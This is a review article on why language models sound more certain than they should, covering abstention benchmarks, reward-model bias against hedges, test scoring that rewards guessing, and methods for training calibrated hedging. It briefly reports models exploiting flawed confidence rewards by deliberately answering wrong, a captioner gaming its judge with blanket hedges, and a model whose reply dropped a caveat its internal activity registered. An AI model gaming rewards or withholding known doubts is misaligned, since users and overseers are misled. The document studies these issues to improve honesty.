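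The low uncertainty scores partly reflect the scoring method, which penalised models for never describing a forecast as "completely uncertain". That would have been an odd description of any forecast in the experiment, since even the vaguest had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B to 0.54. They also note that cautious wording about cancer or floods may sometimes be appropriate.

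GPT-5.4's likelihood score is the more informative result because it shows that the model can reliably turn "85%" into "very likely". So when a recent model's own hedges don't match its errors, the cause is more likely to be that its confidence doesn't affect its wording than that it lacks the words for hedging. But the test gave the model the number and a fixed list of words, and a chatbot answering a question about spironolactone has neither.

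### The newest models

None of these studies of wording covered the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable models. The figures available for late 2026 mostly concern abstention, which is easier to score than wording. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a widely used test of abstention, in which models answer factual questions from many fields and lose points for wrong answers but not for declining. Artificial Analysis' October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) and a "hallucination rate" (the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right).

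Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 knew the most, with 68% of its answers right, but its net score was 46. The rest follows from simple arithmetic:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 7% |
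| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 24% |

A lay user who accepted every answer from Gemini 4 Carbon would accept far fewer errors than one who did the same with Claude Fable 5.1, but would also go without an answer much more often. Which model is better for users depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right one.

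The hallucination rate can mislead on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the three highest, so it must have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly.

Newer models do not always abstain more. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two models' net scores were too close to tell apart. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1 is equivalent to 57, higher than the 46 for Fable 5.1. At least part of that gap comes from the question sets, because Anthropic used the public questions in September and Artificial Analysis then removed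 those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Such tests do not measure hedging. Anthropic graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, so "I'm not sure, but it may be 1912" counts the same as "1912" alone. Some of Claude Fable 5.1's wrong answers may have included clear warnings that the score does not reflect. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas many chatbots can search the web.

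Another part of Anthropic's system card looks more directly at whether a model's doubts appear in its replies. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and applied it mostly to transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1 that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some of them, the internal activity indicated that a caveat was important, but the reply left it out. Because the researchers chose mostly flagged transcripts, the finding does not show how often this happens in everyday use. It does suggest that a recent model's answer can omit a relevant doubt that is present in its internal activity.

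## Why do models sound surer than they should?

A model that shows internal signs of doubt but still gives a plain answer probably learned to do so in training. Researchers have two main explanations. The first is that people who compare model replies tend to choose those without hedges, which trains models to leave hedges out. The second is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which trains models to guess. The first explains missing hedges and the second explains missing abstentions, though people often confuse the two.

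### How people's ratings become a penalty on hedges

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it on examples of good replies, and after that on people's preferences. Raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any reply a score. Under the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

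1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a reply that scores two points higher should win about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores. If raters choose unhedged replies even slightly more often, the reward model can learn to take points off for hedges, and the language model can learn to avoid them even when its doubt is justified.

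Zhou and colleagues, who ran the Marvin tests, looked for this bias in models and data from 2023. They gave a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with strengtheners 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86. By the standard formula for comparing reward scores, the plain version should beat the hedged one more than 99% of the time. But these replies stopped before naming a city, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers.

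The human choices behind the scores were much more even. Zhou and colleagues examined the collections of rated texts that OpenAssistant had used, which included data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted how many texts contained each kind of wording:

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also slightly preferred plain texts to those with strengtheners. A model that learned from these choices would write mostly plain statements, which readers trust almost as much as statements with "I'm sure".

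Raters may have rejected hedged texts because those texts also tended to be vaguer or less accurate, so these counts don't prove that raters dislike hedging itself.

Comparing models from different stages of training gives some further evidence that preference training makes them sound surer. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained version and the version trained on example replies both used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version trained on preferences did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its pretrained and final versions. This reversal can occur even though raters did not favour strengtheners, because most of the prompts in this test asked the model to express its certainty or uncertainty, and a model that has to choose between the two will score better with a strengthener.

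### Do newer reward models have the same bias?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided the problem of unequal answers by changing only the words that introduced the answer. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones, including the one that led a public ranking at the time.

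A reward model that can judge the answers should rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five reward models instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. In the cases behind that fall, a language model would get a higher reward for stating a wrong answer plainly than for giving the right one tentatively.

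Fein and colleagues partly corrected the bias against hedged replies without retraining. They averaged each reward model's internal activity over hedged replies and over plain ones, and removed the component that differed before the model produced its score. The corrected models scored plain answers higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked them wrongly. So the models already had some information about which answers were doubtful, but their general bias against hedges had hidden it. Their average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

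A similar correction for statements such as "confidence: high" had mixed results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence a reward model preferred and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Fein and colleagues did not test whether a language model trained on the corrected scores would hedge better.

Newer systems may share the bias toward stated certainty that Zhou and colleagues found in raters. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models put uncertainty into words, cites work that found a bias toward high-certainty responses in both a reward model and a language model trained directly on preferences.

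The bias also seems to depend on the training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen reply tended to contain more hedges. After training, the correlation between the model's preference for a reply and how many more hedges that reply contained than the other rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen replies were also longer and had more exclamation marks, so this was not a clean test of hedging. But it gives some reason to think that different preference data could produce a reward model that doesn't penalise hedges.

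Some developers penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training an image-captioning model, in which another model judges the claims in each caption. The captioning model could exploit this judge by adding "possibly" to every claim. To prevent this, the method allows more hedges in longer captions and cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge over the limit, so five extra hedges leave about 61% of the reward. This is a sensible defence against blanket hedging, but the penalty is based only on word counts, so it can also punish justified doubt.

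### Why guessing never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions, and would guess right on a quarter of the other 40. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A developer who compares them by accuracy will pick the second model, even though it misleads users more.

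Two real models show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5 mini, but o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. The comparison comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*.

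The remedy they propose is to take points off for errors. If a test designer wants models to answer only when their chance of being right is above some threshold t, each wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 60% chance it loses 0.6 points, so it should abstain. In the earlier example, the guessing model's score would fall from 70 to −20, while the cautious model would keep its 60.

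To show how scoring can discourage a safer design, Kalai and colleagues added a simple check to four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The researchers then scored the replies in two ways:

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | One point off per error, no check | One point off per error, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
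| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy score but raised its score when wrong answers were penalized. For GPT-5, it cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, while right answers fell by seven percentage points. A company that advertised accuracy would have had a reason to leave the check out.

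*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes two ways scoring can affect models. Developers use test results to decide which models to release, and they also train models directly on questions with known answers. One common method for training on mathematics problems rewards a reply only if it contains the right number, so "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. Changing how a public test scores "I don't know" would not change that reward unless developers also used the test for training.

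### Why grading does not explain missing hedges

None of this rewards a model for dropping a hedge, because these tests, like the tests of abstention, count a hedged answer the same as an unhedged one. A model could hedge every doubtful guess without losing accuracy.

Right-or-wrong grading explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why their answers sound sure. The bias in preference data better explains the confident wording. A model under both pressures would learn to guess and to state its guesses without hedging.

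Penalties for errors don't reward hedging either. With a three-point penalty, a wrong answer loses three points whether or not it carries a warning, so the proposed reform would lead to more abstentions but not more hedges. Some lay users could even be worse off, if a model gave no answer where it would otherwise have given a useful, clearly hedged guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that tests should also handle phrases such as "I would guess" and that their division into right, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple.

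In practice, grading may not be completely neutral about wording. In Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a language model graded replies from small open models and counted 7.7% of them as abstentions even though their first sentence did not decline to answer. If a grader sometimes treats a heavily hedged answer as an abstention, a correct answer can lose its point because of its hedging. Moon did not measure how often correct answers lose points this way.

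### Would pretraining alone make models overconfident?

The problem may start earlier, before any ratings or tests. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why pretrained models make plausible false statements even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof uses the model to classify statements as valid or invalid, and shows that the model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying them. A model that has never learned someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from a wrong one, so any birthday it gives for that person will usually be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

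A model can be wrong often without being overconfident. In pretraining, the less probability a model gave to the word that came next, the more it is penalised. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a word is the right continuation 70% of the time. A model that gives it 95%, and the only alternative 5%, has an average penalty of about 0.93, while one that gives it 70% has a penalty of about 0.61. Pretraining therefore pushes the probabilities toward the true frequencies. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less well calibrated.

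Moon's results on newer open models point the same way. In four families of small models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was an average of 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferences than after the earlier training on example replies, while accuracy hardly changed. Overconfidence here means the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus the share of its choices that were right. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number removed most of the difference, and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well at both stages. Preference training had therefore exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful. The comparison covers only small models from four related families, so it may not hold for the largest models.

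These measurements concern internal confidence, but pretraining can also lead a calibrated model to state wrong answers without hedges. People usually state a birthday as a plain fact, and a model that imitates their text will do the same even when its probability is spread over many dates. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that the use of hedges in pretraining text varies by subject, so models may also copy a subject's usual style instead of hedging according to their internal confidence.

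OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the argument for general readers, says that false answers are not inevitable because a model can always abstain, so changing the incentives could still help. Better search tools would reduce errors but would not remove the incentive to guess, because accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

### Have the tests changed?

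In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit, and its marking guide suggested that an abstention could score below a fair reply containing false claims. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* made the same criticism of four tests that it described as dominating leaderboards. But all four date from 2019 to 2021, so they are weak evidence about newer tests.

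Some newer tests count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Under the net score used by Artificial Analysis and Anthropic, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it had a record accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience, but it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on nearly nine in ten of the questions it did not get right, according to the website Live in the Future. By October, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about as often on a revised set of questions, with far fewer errors. High accuracy therefore does not require constant guessing, though nobody has shown that the new scoring caused the improvement.

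*AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy. It lets them decline questions and reports wrong answers and declined questions separately. It treats the error rate as its main safety measure, because staff can pass a declined question to a person. But accuracy is still its primary measure, and models answer by filling in a fixed form, so they cannot hedge their answers.

New scoring methods can also reward overconfidence by accident. *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about what is visible in images, gives a quarter of a point for abstaining. Stating high confidence raises the score for a right answer but doesn't lower it for a wrong one, which always earns nothing. A model would do best by claiming full confidence in every answer it gives.

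Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, as some human exams do, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. When they added such instructions to SimpleQA, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose but still guessed too often. With penalties of three or nine points, every model without the added check would have scored higher by declining every question.

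The small models in Moon's study hardly responded to the stakes. An instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should not reduce abstention. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, the threshold had almost no effect on whether they gave it.

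## Can models be trained to say how sure they are?

Training can make a model sound surer than it should, but the model often still contains some information about which of its answers are doubtful. Researchers have tried five main ways of getting that information into the answers: giving models better instructions, training them on hedged examples, adjusting their internal activity, rewarding them for stating their confidence accurately, and rewriting their answers afterwards. All five help on short factual questions, but they don't all have the same goal.

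Some methods train models to hedge faithfully, so that the wording matches the model's internal confidence. A model that gives the same answer six times in ten should sound about 60% sure. Other methods aim for calibration, where the wording matches how often the model is right. The two goals conflict when a model keeps making the same mistake. If it answers "Yes" to the spironolactone question every time, the faithful reply is a plain "Yes", while a calibrated reply would express some doubt.

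To measure faithfulness, researchers usually have another language model rate how confident an answer sounds, from 0 to 1, and compare the rating with the first model's internal confidence. The answer's score is 1 minus the gap between the two. For example, an answer with no hedging is rated 1, so if the internal confidence is 0.6, the gap is 0.4 and the answer scores 0.6. They average the scores within each of ten bands of internal confidence, then average the ten results. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its average gap across the bands is about one half.

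### Better instructions

The easiest method is to change only the prompt. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) began by testing 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the range only to 0.50–0.62, even when the researchers picked the best request for each set of questions.

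They then had a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a standing instruction for the model that would answer the questions. The most effective instructions described that model as good at metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking, and gave examples of hedges. To find out which part mattered, the researchers also tested instructions that kept the hedges but didn't mention metacognition. The table shows faithfulness scores on PopQA, a set of questions, many of them about obscure facts.

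| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges | Hedges and metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

Instructions without the metacognitive part achieved roughly half to three-quarters of the improvement, although Liu and colleagues call that part crucial. Much of the benefit may come from showing a model what hedges look like. The method leaves accuracy largely unchanged, works on models whose internals are secret and requires only a longer prompt.

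### Training on the model's own hedged answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built hedging into the model itself. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works like this:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. This is the model's confidence in that answer.
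3. Look up a hedge for that level of confidence in a table.
4. Have a second model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

The hedges depend only on how closely the model's answers to the same question agree, so training doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Once trained, the model can hedge an answer without generating nine others to compare it with.

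The researchers trained three small open models on 5,654 PopQA questions. The faithfulness score of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on other PopQA questions. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training each model took about two and a half hours on a single high-end processor, very little by the field's standards.

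### Adjusting the model's internal activity

Another method changes the model's internal activity while it is answering. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, treated that activity as a long list of numbers. They averaged the lists for the questions a model answered most doubtfully, did the same for those it answered least doubtfully, and subtracted the second average from the first. Shifting the model's activity in the direction of this difference made its answers more hesitant, and shifting it the opposite way made them more assertive.

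The researchers sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. If the meanings varied more than the answer's wording suggested, and a detector classified the answer as likely to be wrong, they shifted the model toward expressing more doubt, in proportion to the gap. The table shows averages over three sets of trivia questions, before and after this adjustment.

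| Model | Wrong, no hedge: before | Wrong, no hedge: after | Wrong, hedged: after | Declined: before | Declined: after | Right: before | Right: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% | 27.9% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 21.2% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% | 22.1% | 35.7% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 62.9% |

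Confident errors fell by about 30% on average across the four models, with a small drop in right answers. Hedging accounted for only part of the fall in confident errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fell by 10.1 percentage points, but only 3.4% of answers ended up as hedged errors. The rest of the improvement came from the model declining to answer more often, which suggests that pushing small models toward doubt makes them decline to answer as well as hedge.

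Some of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction. On one set of questions, random pushes of similar strength cut Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, while pushes in the right direction cut them to 26.2%. The method requires access to the model's internals and either repeated sampling or a small add-on program, which predicts the uncertainty somewhat less well.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

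Reinforcement learning can use the right answers to teach a model when to hedge, which none of these three methods does. The model tries many answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) kept the usual reward of one point for a right answer, but also had the model state its confidence and subtracted a penalty for being too sure or not sure enough.

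The penalty is the squared error, also known as the Brier score. It is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the right-hand side doesn't depend on what the model states. The second part is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalties are:

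| Stated confidence | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

A scoring rule with this property is called "proper". Used alone, this rule would let a model avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The extra point for a right answer closes this loophole. With honest confidence, the average reward is p − p × (1 − p), or p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing, so the model maximizes its average reward by giving its best answer and stating its confidence honestly.

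Some other proper scoring rules still reward a model for deliberately answering wrong with near-zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, as in pretraining, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and honestly reports 30% confidence earns an average of 0.30 for accuracy and loses 0.61 in penalties, for a total of −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero does better, earning about 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models learn to exploit rewards with this kind of flaw.

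They also proved that rewards without the flaw are closely related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues want tests to use. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is a weighted average of the scores a model would earn on such a test at every possible threshold. Developers can change the weights to make a model lean toward underconfidence, which might suit medical questions better than trivia.

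Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have reason to be unsure. They trained a second copy with the usual reward, and tested both versions on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

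| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind | With confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | With confidence penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the usual reward, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The penalty made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy. The main drawback is length, because the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating it and writes about 2.7 times as much text on the original kind of question. When the researchers told it to skip this reasoning, its answers were only slightly longer than the other model's, and its calibration error was still 0.09.

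Later work has refined the training. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) bases its confidence targets on how often the original model answers each question correctly over repeated attempts.

### Turning the number into words

The models that Damani and colleagues trained state a number, and a hedge has to be in words. The simplest solution is a fixed table. Eikema and colleagues based theirs on a review of research into how people interpret such phrases:

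| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Impossible |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| Over 90% | Certain |

With a fixed table that matches phrases to confidence levels, an answer with 70% confidence begins "It is likely that". This avoids a problem that Liu and Cohan found, in which a model's own phrases express different levels of confidence from one task to another. But the table works badly when confidence is low. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained OLMo model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", which leaves the user without the director's name.

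This happened often on PopQA, where the model called 34% of its own answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". Those words firmly deny the answer, but the model was only uncertain among many guesses. "I'm not sure, but it may be" would describe that uncertainty better. The faithfulness score doesn't capture this difference, and it barely changed (from 0.78 to 0.80) when the researchers used a different set of phrases.

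Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, used a more flexible method that rewrites an answer after the model has produced it:

1. Generate 20 answers to a question, group them by meaning and take one from the largest group.
2. Estimate the model's confidence in it, for example from the size of that group.
3. Correct this estimate using questions with known answers, so that it is better calibrated.
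4. Search a list of hedges for the five that sound closest to that level of confidence.
5. Have another model rewrite the answer with the help of those hedges.

The list records how confident each hedge sounds and how much readers would disagree about that. When the researchers gave the rewriting model the corrected estimate without any suggested hedges, its wording matched the estimate less closely. When they measured confidence by agreement between answers, the full method reduced calibration error by 45% to 59%, depending on the set of questions.

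That measure means the method takes a lot of computation, since every reply requires 20 answers and a rewrite. The correction in step 3 changes how strong the hedges are but normally leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't make the underlying signal better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Faithful hedging seems to carry over well to new questions. OLMo 2 13B learned to hedge on PopQA and scored 0.78 on that set, and 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets it had not trained on. The direction that Ji and colleagues found using one set of questions worked almost as well on two other sets as directions found using those sets. But all of these were short trivia questions, so this is a fairly easy test. *MetaFaith* offers broader evidence, because its instructions also helped with mathematics, science and common sense.

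Calibration is harder to transfer to unfamiliar questions. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on the six other sets. On those sets, the model was sometimes highly confident in several contradictory answers, with confidence levels adding up to more than 100%. Yeh and colleagues' method still reduced calibration error on unfamiliar questions by 12% to 62%, depending on the questions and how the researchers measured the model's confidence. Agreement between answers was the most reliable measure, with reductions of at least 30%.

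This difference makes sense because a model hedges faithfully if its wording matches its confidence. To be calibrated, it must also account for how often it is right at that level of confidence, which varies by subject.

The most encouraging result for lay users is that discrimination hardly fell on new subjects in Damani and colleagues' main experiment, from 0.69 to 0.68. The model's percentages on those subjects were too high or too low, but they still gave some indication of which answers to check. Discrimination fell further, from 0.67 to 0.60, when a second model that the researchers had trained on mathematics was tested on other subjects.

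### The argument for hedging instead of eliminating errors

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers should make faithful hedging a goal in its own right. (Yona also worked on *MetaFaith*.) They think models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They suspect models may never be able to tell all their right answers from their wrong ones.

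A model that avoids errors by declining to answer when it is unsure can also withhold many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would withhold about 28% of its right answers, and the share withheld would become negligible only at about 0.95.

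A model that is unsure of an answer can hedge instead of abstaining. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the right answers and attaches a warning to all 100, including the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues would call an error a hallucination only if the model states it with confidence. They also consider faithful hedging more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model needs access only to its own confidence, not to the truth.

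A model's words can match its confidence and still mislead users when that confidence is wrong. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can fix them. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models can also be confidently wrong. For someone with acne, an honest mistake about spironolactone is no better than any other mistake, and it may be harder to catch if the model usually hedges well and the user has learned to trust its plain statements.

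Hedging is also subject to the same limit as abstention. Suppose the simulated model answered every question and hedged the answers it would otherwise have withheld. Reading the 5% target as a share of all questions, 1,000 answers would divide roughly like this:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 390 | 200 | 34% |
| Not hedged | 360 | 50 | 12% |

A user who rejected every hedged answer to a yes-or-no question would do worse than one who ignored the hedges, because about two-thirds of the hedged answers are right. A user who checked all 590 hedged answers could catch up to 200 errors. If a model is poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, withholding the uncertain answers would deprive users of many right ones. Faithful hedging lets users see those answers but leaves them to do the checking. This is a good arrangement for people who can check,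 but its benefit is much less clear for people who can't.

Some researchers think that better tools will find a clearer signal of truth inside models, which would make both hedging and abstention more useful. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact. Results from reinforcement learning give the optimists some support. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, the model's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.69 after training with the confidence penalty. But 0.69 is slightly below the range in which Yona and colleagues think eliminating errors would sacrifice too much.

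They also identify practical problems with training models to hedge. The right hedge depends on the information a model has at the time, so examples of hedging go out of date as further training adds to it. A model might also pick up a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its own confidence. Such a model could look faithful on a set of obscure questions but fail to hedge on a common question that it gets wrong.

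### Tests with people

None of the five methods came with an experiment on whether people accept fewer wrong answers from the improved model. Liu and colleagues asked people to compare answers produced with *MetaFaith* instructions with answers produced by a simple request to express uncertainty. People preferred the *MetaFaith* answers in 83% of comparisons, but someone can prefer an answer for its honesty and still act on it when it is wrong.

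The other teams mostly used language models in place of human readers. Yeh and colleagues had three small models judge how confident each answer sounded, then checked these judgments against human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues. But such ratings measure how people interpret a phrase, not what they do after reading it. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues gives some reason to expect a benefit, although wording that matched the model's confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate.

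Stengel-Eskin and colleagues took a different approach in 2024. As Damani and colleagues describe it, the model's reward depends on how confident a listener judges it to be. This is closer to what a lay user needs, because even a hedge that matches the model's confidence perfectly is of little use if the reader misunderstands it.

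## Would a company lose users by offering a model that hedges?

Developers can make models hedge in several ways, one of which needs only a longer prompt, yet chatbots still rarely hedge. A common explanation is that users prefer confident answers and will use and pay for whichever chatbot gives them. On this account, companies see that preference in their ratings and usage figures, so they train hedges out of their models or never put them in.

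In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed that tests of language models should stop rewarding guesses. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield replied in *The Conversation* that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions.

The argument could fail at any step. People may dislike hedges but not leave because of them, and companies may keep hedges rare for reasons unrelated to revenue.

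### Do hedges make people want to use a chatbot less?

The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the commercial argument some support. At the end, participants used a five-point scale to rate four statements about wanting to use the system. The average rating was 3.25 in the control group, 2.91 in the group that saw first-person hedges and 3.36 in the group that saw general hedges. The first-person group's average was significantly lower than both of the others, by about a third of a standard deviation or slightly more.

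Designers face a trade-off, because the hedges that reduced overreliance most also made people less willing to use the system. They did not make the system seem less able or honest, though. Ratings of its trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the control group (3.90), the group shown first-person hedges (3.86) and the group shown general ones (4.00).

But the system in that experiment was wrong half the time and hedged half of its answers, so it was sensible to want to use it less. People in the control group might have felt the same if they had known how often it was wrong. A more accurate system that hedged one answer in twenty might put off very few people.

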